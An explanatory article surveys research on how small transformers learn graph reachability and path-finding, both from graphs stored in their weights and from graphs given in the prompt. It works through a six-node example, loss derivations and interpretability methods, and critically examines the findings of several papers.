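# How Small Transformers Learn Graph Connectivity and Shortest-Path Search

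## What are these models asked to do, and how is their search studied?

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over the past few years, researchers have trained very small transformers, some with only one layer, to determine whether a route connects two points in a graph and to find that route. A graph is a set of points and the connections between them. The researchers then examine the trained network's internals to find out what procedure it follows, because a high score often doesn't show whether the network learned to search or learned a rule of thumb that happens to suit its training examples.

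### Graphs, paths and lookahead

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. A directed edge can be followed in only one direction, while an undirected edge can be followed in both. A path is a sequence of different nodes with an edge from each to the next, and its length is the number of edges. Node B is reachable from node A if some path leads from A to B. A shortest path from A to B is one with the fewest edges (several may tie), and its length is the distance from A to B.

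The example throughout is a small directed graph with six nodes and the edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6. It branches at node 1, with one branch leading to node 4 and the other to node 6. Node 4 is reachable from node 1, at distance 3, but not from node 5.

The diameter of a graph is the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for undirected graphs. The definition ignores pairs with no path between them, so a graph in several separate pieces still has a finite diameter, whereas the more common convention makes it infinite. The example graph has directed edges and a diameter of 3. If its edges were undirected, its diameter would be 5, the distance between nodes 4 and 6.

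Two tables hold what a searcher needs to know about a graph. The adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever an edge leads from one node to another. The reachability matrix has a 1 wherever some path does, whatever its length, and by convention every node reaches itself. For the example, with the starting node as the row and the destination as the column:

```
          adjacency         reachability
to:       1 2 3 4 5 6       1 2 3 4 5 6
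from 1    0 1 0 0 1 0       1 1 1 1 1 1
from 2    0 0 1 0 0 0       0 1 1 1 0 0
from 3    0 0 0 1 0 0       0 0 1 1 0 0
from 4    0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 1 0 0
from 5    0 0 0 0 0 1       0 0 0 0 1 1
from 6    0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 1
```

The adjacency and reachability matrices together give the next step on a path from node 1 to node 4. Row 1 of the adjacency matrix has 1s for nodes 2 and 5, the possible next steps. Column 4 of the reachability matrix has a 1 for node 2 and a 0 for node 5, so the next step is node 2. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *ALPINE* that a model can store part of both matrices. They write the reachability matrix with the goal as the row instead of the column.

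The reachability matrix can also be computed from the adjacency matrix. Setting every diagonal cell to 1 makes staying put count as a step. Each entry of the matrix's k-th power then counts the k-step walks between two nodes, and is positive exactly when the distance between them is at most k. In the example, the third power is already positive wherever the reachability matrix has a 1.

How hard is a given question? Distance is a poor guide, since a long path without forks requires no choice at all. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead before it can tell the right first move from a wrong one. Let P be the path from start to goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths out of the start that share no other node with P. The lookahead is then

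L = min { |P|, max |Sᵢ| },

where the bars stand for length. For start 1 and goal 4, P is 1→2→3→4, with three edges, and its only rival is 1→5→6, with two. The lookahead is therefore 2. A searcher could follow the correct branch for three steps until it meets the goal, but it can also follow the wrong branch for two steps, find a dead end at 6 and settle on node 2 by elimination. The formula takes the cheaper option.

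Three families of graph recur in the experiments. A random (Erdős–Rényi) graph includes each possible edge independently with the same probability. Ye and colleagues used 20 nodes and a probability of 0.08, which gives about 15 of the 190 possible edges. A directed acyclic graph has no path from a node back to itself, and is usually built by putting the nodes in a row and pointing every edge to the right. The example graph is of this kind, so all the 1s in its adjacency matrix lie above the diagonal. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, draw such edges at random and also build a layered version, in which edges run only from one layer of nodes to the next.

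Random graphs are a weak test of search because they rarely require much lookahead. When Saparov and colleagues generated ten million random acyclic graphs with 41 nodes, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely unlikely. A star graph avoids this problem by having several separate chains of equal length leading out from a central node. The start is at the centre and the goal is at the end of one chain, so the lookahead equals the chain length. Adding the edge 6→7 to the example would make it a star graph with two chains of three edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this task as "path-star" in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They chose the shape because only the first move is difficult; after that, each node has a single outgoing edge. They also point out that the problem is easy to solve backwards, because there is only one edge to follow at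 each step from the goal to the centre.

### Why researchers chose this task

Graph search has an exact answer that a few lines of ordinary code can compute, and a program can generate an endless supply of new questions. Saparov and colleagues trained some of their models on 883 million examples and removed any training example that also appeared in the test set. Researchers lack this control with large language models. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Journey* that a good score on a mathematics benchmark cannot distinguish reasoning from retrieval when the test questions may have been in the training data. Small networks also make the later analysis practical, because some of the methods rerun the network many times for every input.

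Graph search also stands in for other tasks. In a logic whose rules all have the form "if A, then B", each statement is a node, each rule is an edge, and a proof of one statement from another is a path. Saparov and colleagues illustrate this with facts about an animal called Alice. Being a mammal implies both having fur and being warm-blooded, and being warm-blooded implies being able to shiver. To prove from "Alice is a mammal" that Alice can shiver, a model must choose "Alice is warm-blooded" as the next step, which is the same problem as picking the right neighbour in a graph. When they rewrote the edges as sentences of this kind, training went much as it had with numbers. Khona and colleagues treat the positions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as nodes and the legal moves as edges, and Wang and colleagues make a similar case for planning in general. A model that cannot find a path is unlikely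 to handle richer logics that include this one, but success at finding paths doesn't show that a model can handle a rule with two conditions, which no single edge expresses.

Another reason, according to Ye and colleagues, is that the task has a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training graphs without any search. In a typical random graph, two nodes with many edges each are probably connected, so a model can score well by counting edges. The rule fails on graphs made of two separate, densely connected clusters, so these graphs can be used to test whether a model has learned to search or to count edges.

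### The graph in the weights, or the graph in the prompt

The experiments fall into two settings. In one, all the training data comes from a single fixed graph, and the prompt names only a start and a goal. The model has to learn the graph's edges from the training paths and store them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wang and colleagues write each training example as the start, the goal and then a path between them, so the example graph would yield sequences such as `1 4 1 2 3 4`. At test time the model receives `1 4` and has to generate the path.

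In the other setting every example brings a new graph, written out as a list of edges in the prompt. With a semicolon for the marker that closes an edge and a question mark for the marker that opens the question, the example becomes

`1 2 ; 2 3 ; 3 4 ; 1 5 ; 5 6 ? 1 4`

Cohen and colleagues also add a list of the nodes, and they shuffle the edges and renumber the nodes afresh each time. The same graph and the same question might next appear as

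`2 3 ; 6 1 ; 4 6 ; 1 5 ; 4 2 ? 4 5`

Memorizing facts about a particular node number doesn't help, so the weights have to encode a procedure. Ye and colleagues give the network the adjacency matrix, one row per node, instead of a list of edges.

Results for graphs given in the prompt do not carry over to graphs stored in a model's weights. On the star-graph task, models trained in the ordinary way fail when the graph is in the prompt, even if it is small. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead trained models to memorize one very large star graph, and these models succeeded on goals whose full paths were not in the training data.

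The experiments also differ in the answer they require. A yes-or-no model outputs whether any path exists, which is yes for the example. A next-node model outputs the first move, 2, and a whole-path model outputs `1 2 3 4`. Khona and colleagues use a yes-or-no answer, which the model gives either after writing out the intermediate nodes (stepwise inference) or immediately (direct inference).

| Study | Where the graph is | Kind of graph | Answer |
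|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | weights | directed | whole path |
| Khona and colleagues | weights | directed acyclic, random or layered | yes or no, with or without the intermediate nodes |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | weights | star | whole path |
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | prompt | star | whole path |
| Saparov and colleagues | prompt | directed acyclic, including star | next node |
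| Cohen and colleagues | prompt | undirected, connected, 3 to 10 nodes | whole shortest path |
| Ye and colleagues | prompt, as a matrix | undirected, random | yes or no for every pair of nodes |

The scoring rules differ too, so accuracy figures from different rows are not comparable. Saparov and colleagues accept any next node that lies on some path to the goal, and Wang and colleagues accept any valid path, even if it is not the shortest. Ye and colleagues use a much stricter exact-match score, which counts a 20-node graph as correct only if the model gets all 400 entries of the reachability matrix right. Cohen and colleagues also measure path length in nodes, while most others count edges, so their path of length 4 has three edges.

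### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are mostly node numbers and a few markers. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. The vector starts as a code for the token, usually combined with a code for its position. Each layer reads the vectors and adds to them, so after the last layer a token's vector is its starting code plus everything the layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the network communicate.

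Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. An attention head computes three smaller vectors from every token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j and turns the results into weights that add up to 1 over all j:

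weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d ),

where d is the size of the query and key vectors, and softmax is the function that converts a row of scores into positive weights with that sum. The head then adds to token i a weighted mixture of the other tokens' values. Keys and queries thus settle where information comes from, and values settle what arrives. A layer may have several heads working side by side.

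Looking up an edge in a list shows why layers matter. Suppose a model has just written node 2 and needs the node that follows it. In an early layer, a head at the 3 in the edge `2 3` can copy in the information that the preceding token is 2. In a later layer, a head at the final 2 can match its query against the keys of tokens that carry this information and retrieve the 3. Barez and colleagues describe such a pair of heads, called an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns in text. The later head depends on what the earlier one wrote, so neither can do the lookup alone. If each step of a search depends on the one before it in the same way, a network with few layers can search only a limited distance.

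In ordinary language models, a token can use information only from the tokens before it. Saparov et al. and Ye et al. remove this restriction. Saparov et al. do so because their edges come in random order, and processing one edge may require information from any other.

Most of the other models train by next-token prediction. The network turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the sequence. On `1 4 1 2 3 4`, the model has to predict 2 from `1 4 1`, then 3 from `1 4 1 2`, then 4. During training it always receives the correct earlier nodes, even where its own prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. When it generates a path in use, it receives its own earlier predictions instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish these two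 settings because a model may fail either because it cannot recover from its own mistakes or because training never taught it the right first move.

### How to find out what a network computes

If a model correctly names 2 as the next node in the example, a linear probe can help show whether it also represents the fact that 4 is reachable from 2. A researcher collects a node's residual-stream vectors over many graphs and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, since, as Barez and colleagues stress, a vector can contain leftover information that no later layer reads. The classifier may also have learned a correlate, such as the number of edges at the node. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success comes from its own flexibility.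 Low accuracy does not show that the property is absent, because it may be encoded in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

Attention maps, which display the weights of each head, are even easier to produce. Cohen and colleagues used them to identify heads that focus on edges containing the current node and others that focus on edges containing the target. These patterns are a good source of hypotheses, but Barez and colleagues note that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. For example, Saparov and colleagues found that in some layers a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one.

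To show that a network uses an internal value, researchers have to change the value and see how the answer changes. In ablation, they replace it with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and check whether the answer gets worse. Ablating a direction found by a probe tests whether that direction affects the answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a value usually carries several pieces of information, and ablation removes all of them.

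Activation patching replaces the value with one from another run instead of erasing it. In the example graph, the right next node is 2 when the goal is 4, and 5 when the goal is 6. The researcher runs the goal-6 prompt, saves one internal vector, then runs the goal-4 prompt with that vector pasted in. If the model no longer answers 2, the original vector was necessary for that answer. Pasting the vector from the goal-4 run into the goal-6 run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer 2.

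Corrupting components and restoring them can give different results. When an answer needs two components jointly, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not repair it. When two components do the same job, corrupting one may change little because the other still does that job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the original component still had a visible effect but looked less important than it was. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers identify for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of it.

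Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts give the same graph but different goals, patching shows where the network stores the goal and how the goal determines its choice. It misses any component that only reads the edges, because that component does the same thing in both runs. To find that component, the researcher has to change an edge.

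## What does a model store when it learns one graph from example paths?

Wang and colleagues derived mathematically what a model's weights store after next-token training on paths from one graph, then inspected trained models to check. They found a good copy of the adjacency matrix and a reachability matrix with gaps. Researchers have since mostly debated those gaps.

### An algorithm that needs only two tables

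Each training line in *ALPINE* has the form `s t s a b c t` (start, goal, then the path), followed by an end-of-line marker. When the model generates a path, it cannot try a branch and backtrack, because every node it writes becomes part of the answer.

Wang and colleagues compare the model with a simple algorithm that uses both the adjacency matrix and the reachability matrix. From the current node u, the algorithm moves to a random node k that has an edge from u and can reach t, and repeats until it arrives at t. With only the adjacency matrix, it would run into dead ends, and with only the reachability matrix, it would jump to nodes that have no edge from u.

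They then set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it carries out this algorithm. One layer and one attention head are enough, with vectors that have only two more entries than there are nodes. The head puts practically all its attention on the second token, which is the goal t, and its value weights contain the reachability matrix, so it fetches the row that marks every node able to reach t. The feed-forward part contains the adjacency matrix and adds the row that marks every node one step from u. A node marked in both rows scores 2c, where c is some large constant, while any other node scores at most c + 1, so the softmax gives nearly all the probability to nodes marked in both rows. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

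### How the loss fills in the tables

To answer that, Wang and colleagues analyse a stripped-down version of the one-layer model. They fix the attention on the goal token, drop the normalization steps, reduce the feed-forward part to a single matrix M, and give each node its own separate input and output dimension. Call the head's value matrix V. The score for moving to node k then has only two parts, one looked up from the current node u and the other from the goal t:

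score(k) = M[u, k] + V[t, k]

p(k | u, t) = exp(score(k)) / Σₗ exp(score(l))

Let N(u, t, k) be the number of times the training data contains a move from u to k on a path with goal t, and let N(u, t) be the number of moves from u with goal t, whatever the next node. The loss is the sum of −N(u, t, k) · log p(k | u, t) over all u, t and k. The logarithm splits into M[u, k] + V[t, k], minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, and the derivative of that last term with respect to any one score is just the probability p. Collecting terms gives

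∂loss/∂M[u, k] = Σₜ ( N(u, t) · p(k | u, t) − N(u, t, k) )

∂loss/∂V[t, k] = Σᵤ ( N(u, t) · p(k | u, t) − N(u, t, k) )

Each bracket is the predicted number of moves to k minus the actual number. Gradient descent lowers a weight when its derivative is positive and raises it when negative.

If the data contains moves out of u but never one to k, the actual count is zero and the predicted count is always a little above zero, so the derivative for M[u, k] stays positive and the entry keeps falling for as long as training lasts. If the data does contain the move from u to k, the derivative turns negative once M[u, k] gets low enough, which stops the fall. Real edges therefore end up with higher entries in M than missing edges, and M becomes a copy of the adjacency matrix.

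The same reasoning applies to V, with the goal in place of the current node. V[t, k] holds up if k ever came next on a training path towards t, and otherwise falls. What V copies is therefore a record of which nodes turned up on the way to which goals. Wang and colleagues call this the observed reachability matrix, as opposed to the true one, and they list three ways for a true connection from k to t to be missing from it:

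- no training path runs from k to t, even if several paths laid end to end would do so
- some path does pass through k and later t, but it carries on to a different goal
- k appears on paths to t only as the start, and the model never has to predict the start as a next node

All three appeared when the stripped-down model was trained on a graph of 10 nodes, using three datasets: the single edges alone, the edges plus 20 per cent of the longer paths, and every possible path. M matched the adjacency matrix in all three cases, while V matched only what that dataset had shown. The graph contains the chain 5→6→7→8→9, and the model learned each link from the two smaller datasets. But V's entries for getting from 5 to 8 and from 5 to 9 stayed low, because no path in those datasets joined them. One path in the second dataset ran from 0 through 2 and 3 to 9, but the model did not record that 2 leads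 to 3, because 3 was not the path's goal.

### What full-size models contain

The stripped-down model assumes that attention always goes to the goal and that the feed-forward part is linear. Wang and colleagues next trained ordinary transformers, without these simplifications, on random directed acyclic graphs of 100 to 500 nodes with an edge probability of 0.05. They put every pair joined by a single edge in training and split the other connected pairs evenly between training and testing. Each training pair came with 20 randomly chosen paths. The models all used vectors of 120 entries and ranged from one layer with one head to six layers with six heads.

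| Nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | above 95 per cent |
| 300 | 91 to 95 per cent |
| 400 and 500 | 80 to 90 per cent in most cases |

Extra heads made almost no difference. Extra layers helped slightly on the larger graphs, where nodes far outnumber vector entries, but a three-layer model did about as well as a six-layer one. This fits the theory that one layer has room for both tables when the vectors are about as long as the number of nodes, and that these models are not running a search that takes several layers.

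In the one-layer, one-head models, nearly all the attention went to the goal token, most clearly at 100 and 200 nodes. One test of whether the feed-forward part keeps the current node and the goal apart compared its output for both together with the sum of its outputs for each alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two results point the same way, was between 0.87 and 0.93. That is close enough to read off an effective version of M, whose large entries matched the real edges almost perfectly. Even in large models, the reachability table again covered only what training had shown.

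They also ran the test on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks in which each arrangement is a node and each legal move is an edge. The theory correctly predicted that certain columns of the reachability table would stay empty. But no test pair in this graph requires joining separate training paths, so the test can't show whether models can do that.

These comparisons read tables from the weights without changing any entries. The evidence that the model relies on the tables is therefore that the derivation predicts them in advance and that the model's errors occur where entries are missing.

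### A query that joins two training paths

Suppose a graph is a single chain, A→B→C→D→E, and that training includes two longer paths: A-B-C with goal C, and C-D-E with goal E. As lines of data these are `A C A B C` and `C E C D E`. The model is then asked for a path from A to E. Every edge it needs is in the training data. With a row for each goal, the reachability entries are:

```
                     A B C D E
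goal C, true         1 1 1 0 0
goal C, observed     0 1 1 0 0
goal E, true         1 1 1 1 1
goal E, observed     0 0 0 1 1
```

The single-edge lines that *ALPINE* always includes, such as `D E D E`, add nothing to these two rows. For goal E, the entries for A, B and C are missing. The missing entry for A does no harm because no edge leads into A. B's entry is missing because no training line contains both B and E, and C's is missing because C appears on a path to E only as the start.

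Suppose each table entry has its ideal value of 0 or 1. For the first move from A, node B gets 1 from the adjacency row and 0 from the reachability row, while D and E get 0 and 1. The three nodes are tied, and none scores 1 in both rows. If A also had an edge to a dead end X, B and X would have identical scores and the model could only guess between them. The second move, from B to C, has the same problem. Once the path reaches C, node D scores 1 in both rows and the model can finish the path.

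Wang and colleagues sort test pairs by degree, the number of such steps from the start to a node that training showed as an intermediate node on a path to the goal. A pair has degree 0 if the start itself is one of these nodes, degree 1 if instead one of its neighbours is, and degree 2 if a neighbour forms a degree-1 pair with the goal. All other pairs have degree 3 or more. In the example, C to E has degree 1, B to E has degree 2, and A to E has degree 3. For pairs of degree 1 or more, the number of moves that the reachability table doesn't support is one less than the degree.

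Wang and colleagues report a significant drop in accuracy on pairs that require joining path segments. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, give the original accuracy as over 90 per cent for degrees 0 and 1 and about 60 per cent for degree 2. They repeated the experiment under harder conditions, with 100 nodes, an edge probability of 0.1, and only 10 per cent of connected pairs in training. Their one-layer, one-head model, trained on ordinary next-token prediction, scored as follows.

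| Degree | Moves without support | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 63.8 |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | 30.8 |

The fall is steep but does not reach zero. A node in these graphs has about five outgoing edges on average, and several may lead to the goal, so a random choice among neighbours will sometimes be right.

Accuracy over all test paths was 89.3 per cent, which almost completely hides the failure on pairs of degree 2 and above. For the average to be that high, these pairs can make up at most about an eighth of the test. The scores above 95 per cent in *ALPINE* could hide a similar failure, since a random graph with half its pairs in training leaves few pairs that require joining paths.

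Nor does a larger model repair the high-degree pairs. Zhong and colleagues found only marginal gains on degree 2 from more layers and heads. With vectors of 120 entries, accuracy on degree-2 pairs went from 63 per cent at 100 nodes to 61 at 200 and 56 at 300. Widening the vectors to 320 entries at 300 nodes left it at 56. Overall accuracy in *ALPINE* depends on whether the vectors have room for the graph, but room is not what the model lacks here. (Zhong and colleagues' own remedy is to have the model predict two or more nodes ahead.)

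### Does the loss rule out new connections?

Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers "cannot deduce non-observed reachabilities" because, by the derivative above, the entry V[t, k] keeps falling if k never came next on a path to t. This could mean that training does nothing to teach the model the connection, or that training pushes the model away from it. In the first case, something else about the model could still supply the right answer.

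A follow-up by much the same group bears directly on this. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, drop the assumption that the score is a sum of two table entries. They let it be any function at all of the current node and the goal, and ask which function minimizes the next-token loss. For a combination that occurs in training, the best prediction copies the observed frequencies:

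p(k | u, t) = N(u, t, k) / N(u, t)

Under the theorem, the output for a combination that never occurs "can be any probability distribution". In the example, current node A never occurs with goal E, so a model that outputs B for that combination has exactly the same loss as one that outputs X. For a model this flexible, the loss therefore has no term that depends on transitive reachability.

The theorem does not support the same paper's stronger conclusion that ordinary training will fail to exploit transitivity. If every answer gives the same loss, the model's answer depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the path the optimizer takes. That answer may well be wrong, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be.

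In the stripped-down model there really is a push against the right answer, though a peculiar one. Consider V[E, B], the entry that would let the model move from A to B. No training line has current node A and goal E. But there are lines with goal E and current node C or D, and the same entry V[E, B] enters the scores there too. At C and D the next node is never B, so the derivative is

N(C, E) · p(B | C, E) + N(D, E) · p(B | D, E),

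which is always positive, and V[E, B] falls. These lines carry no information about whether B leads to E. They lower the entry only because the model reuses it in places where B was never an available move. The effect is self-limiting, because the derivative is proportional to the probability the model still gives to B at C and D, and M[C, B] and M[D, B] are falling at the same time. It never reverses, though. For a goal that never appears in training at all, the derivative is exactly zero and the whole row of V stays where it started.

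The push is stronger when k was a valid next step. Suppose u has an edge to k and k leads to t, but none of the sampled paths to t used that edge. M[u, k] is still high because of paths to other goals, so the model keeps giving k a substantial probability, which raises the loss even though k is a correct move. With 20 random paths for each training pair, this shouldn't happen often near the start of a path, but it would with sparser data.

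Some evidence suggests that this downward push occurs in trained models. On Blocksworld, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between the weights for observed connections and those for real but unobserved connections kept widening during training. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues kept training a model on the same paths past the usual stopping point, and its accuracy on new pairs steadily declined. The derivative predicts both results, although ordinary overfitting could also explain the decline. Wang and colleagues also found that some edges that are rare in the Blocksworld data get low weights, so even the table of edges is an imperfect copy of the training data. Reinforcement learning helped in their experiments mainly because the model then trains on correct paths it generated itself, including ones missing from the original data.

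How much of this carries over to a real transformer depends on the stripped-down model's assumption that every node has its own dimension. Under that assumption, V[E, B] and V[E, C] are separate numbers, and nothing the model learns about C can change its score for B. Real models learn vectors for nodes, so if training changes the vector for C, every score involving C changes too, including scores for combinations that never occurred. A real model could therefore fill in a missing connection even though no term in the loss rewards it. But forcing nodes to share dimensions is not enough to make this happen. When Zhong and colleagues fitted 300 nodes into 120 dimensions, degree-2 accuracy was the same as with 320 dimensions.

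In other set-ups, though, models do fill in connections. The large star graph that Noroozizadeh and colleagues had their models memorize is close to a worst case for the degree test. For the chain ends used in testing, the models had seen only the individual edges. If each edge counts as a one-edge path, the pair of the centre and an unseen chain end has a degree equal to the length of the chain. The models still succeeded, partly because the training data gave the edges in both directions and so included steps from a chain end back towards the centre, whereas *ALPINE* paths run only forwards. In Khona and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote out every node also joined pieces of different training paths.

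### Learning connections from labelled pairs

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) test whether models can tell if two nodes are connected when the training set leaves out that pair. Each training example gives a start, a goal and the label Y or N for whether a path exists, but never the path itself. All the examples come from one fixed graph. The models have four layers, and the learned part of each node's vector has between 32 and 1,024 entries.

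They expected success to depend on whether nodes can be placed in a space where connections are easy to determine. Their standard case is the grid graph. In a two-dimensional grid, each node has a row and a column number, and edges lead one step down or one step right. One node can reach another exactly when neither number would have to decrease, so (2, 3) reaches (4, 3) but not (1, 5). A model that has worked out the coordinates can therefore answer any query with two comparisons and no search, however long the path. They compared grids with graphs made of many separate chains, where the model also has to learn which nodes belong together.

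On two-dimensional grids, the models were close to 100 per cent accurate on unseen pairs at every size from 50 to 800 nodes. On ten separate chains, with a vector size of 256, accuracy was about 60 per cent at 50 nodes, 80 per cent at 100, and close to 100 per cent from 200 nodes upwards. Training accuracy approached 100 per cent in both cases, so at the smaller sizes the models had memorized the chains' training labels without inferring the missing ones.

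A score of 60 per cent is lower than a model could get by ignoring the graph and always answering N. The paper's text describes a test set of 40 connected pairs, the same 40 pairs reversed, and 40 pairs with no path either way, on which always answering N would score 67 per cent. Its pseudocode describes a different mix, on which the same rule would score 83 per cent.

Model size and graph size had very different effects:

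| Graph | Larger vectors, same graph | More nodes, same vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional grid | lower test loss, accuracy nears 100 per cent | accuracy stays high |
| Grid of three to five dimensions | little change | accuracy moves closer to 100 per cent |
| Ten or more chains | no gain in accuracy; with ten chains, test loss rises | sharp rise in accuracy |

At 100 nodes, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent for graphs with one or five chains, then fell steadily with 10, 15 and 20 chains. Increasing the vector size from 256 to 1,024 entries did not help the graphs with many chains, but increasing the number of nodes from 100 to 400 while keeping the number of chains fixed did. The same held for grids with more dimensions, and the five-dimensional grid did much worse than the others at 100 nodes.

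Roy and Saparov attribute the trouble with chains partly to geometry, on the grounds that separate chains do not fit easily into a space of few dimensions. As an argument about one dimension this is correct: numbers on a line are always in some order, so two unconnected chains would look connected. But two dimensions are enough for any number of chains. Take P→Q→R and X→Y→Z, and place the nodes as follows:

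| Node | P | Q | R | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second coordinate | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both coordinates rise along each chain. Between nodes in different chains, one coordinate rises while the other falls, so the rule for grids gives the correct answer, no path. The same method works for ten chains if their order along the second coordinate is the reverse of their order along the first. By the paper's own definition, these are two-dimensional grid graphs, so a suitable placement of the nodes exists, but the models with few nodes per chain fail to find it.

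The other proposed explanation is a lack of training data, and counting connected pairs supports it. Ten chains contain 100 connected pairs at 50 nodes, 450 at 100 nodes, 1,900 at 200 and 31,600 at 800. At 50 nodes, only 60 of the 100 pairs are more than one edge apart. The test set draws its connected pairs from those 60, which removes between a third and two thirds of them from training. A two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes has 2,925 connected pairs, more than six times as many as ten chains with 100 nodes in total. Adding nodes to small chain graphs quickly increases the number of pairs the model can learn from, while adding vector entries doesn't change it.

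The number of connected pairs doesn't fully explain the results, though. The models did much worse on the five-dimensional grid with 100 nodes, which has about 1,400 connected pairs, than on five chains of 20 nodes, which have 950. Some graphs seem harder to place than others even when examples are plentiful.

The near-perfect grid scores count less against *ALPINE* than they seem to. With 100 nodes there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and Roy and Saparov withhold only about a hundred, so their models need to fill in only a few missing entries in an almost complete reachability table. Their training data also includes N labels, which mark some pairs as not connected. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues withhold 90 per cent of the connected pairs, and paths never mark a pair as unreachable. The grid experiments do show that a transformer can give correct answers about connections it was never trained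 on, in a graph stored only in its weights.

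## Why does naming each intermediate node help on a graph the model has memorised?

Roy and Saparov's models had to answer yes or no immediately. A model can instead write out a path first, one node at a time. This can improve the answer even though it adds no information about the graph, since every node comes from the model's own weights. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the improvement to how training data groups facts. A model may have learned two facts without ever seeing them together.

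### Facts that never appear together

In their example, a model trained on Wikipedia is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about countries name the capital and pages about cities describe the climate, but a country's page rarely describes its capital's climate. Once the model has written that the capital is Paris, the page about Paris covers the rest of the question.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Take a chain of random variables, each depending only on the one before it, and train a model on neighbouring pairs alone. The training objective is the usual loss plus a term that pulls every prediction towards a uniform distribution. For a neighbouring pair, the best possible model predicts a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For a distant pair the usual loss contributes nothing, so the best prediction is 1/n, where n is the number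 of values the variable can take. Chaining the neighbouring predictions gives a mixture again, with some weight λ between 0 and 1 on the true probability p. The squared errors are

direct: (p − 1/n)²

chained: (1 − λ)² · (p − 1/n)²

so the chained estimate is closer whenever p differs from 1/n. The uniform guess for distant pairs comes entirely from the added term. Without it the loss would place no constraint on them, just as it places none on a combination of current node and goal that never occurs in the training paths. Trained transformers tended to fall back on the target's overall frequency instead of a uniform guess, which the theorem does not explain.

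The experiments used networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, with 100 random links that determine which variables influence which. A ten-layer transformer trained on a million samples from one network. Each sample showed a small neighbourhood of variables, and 25 chosen pairs never appeared together. The trained model then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the value of the other, either directly or after filling in values for variables in between. Filling in relevant variables made the estimates significantly better, even when the model itself chose which ones, while irrelevant variables did not help. The benefit nearly vanished when each sample showed almost all the variables. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the direct answer was already almost perfect.

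Small neighbourhoods also reduced the amount of training needed. With such data and steps it chose itself, the model closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on all the variables at once, including the 25 pairs, and answering directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well.

### Paths through one memorized graph

Khona and colleagues tested the same idea on graphs stored in the weights. They generated two kinds of directed acyclic graph, each with 200 nodes. In the random graph, each node has an edge to each later node with probability 0.05, or about five outgoing edges on average. The layered graph has ten layers of 20 nodes, with edges only from one layer to the next, so all paths between two given nodes have the same length and long distances are common. The paper gives the same probability of 0.05 for the layered graph,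 but that would produce only about 180 edges. The procedure requires the 200 nodes to be connected, which takes at least 199 edges, so the layered graphs were probably denser.

From each graph they made two data sets, one for stepwise inference and one for direct inference. For start 1 and goal 4 in the small example graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6, the two versions would be

`goal 4 1 2 3 4 path`

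`goal 4 1 path`

and an unconnected pair would end in a "no path" token instead. Both sets contained every single edge, 20 per cent of the connected pairs and an equal number of unconnected pairs. For each connected pair, the stepwise set included all the paths between the two nodes. A separate two-layer model, with vectors of 64 entries, trained on each set. The score was the share of new pairs for which the model ended with the right "path" or "no path" token.

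Stepwise inference was clearly more accurate on both shapes, with a larger lead on the layered graph. It remained more accurate when the researchers replaced 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training tokens with random ones. Its lead shrank as they raised the edge probability from 0.08 to 0.12, presumably because denser graphs have shorter paths between nodes.

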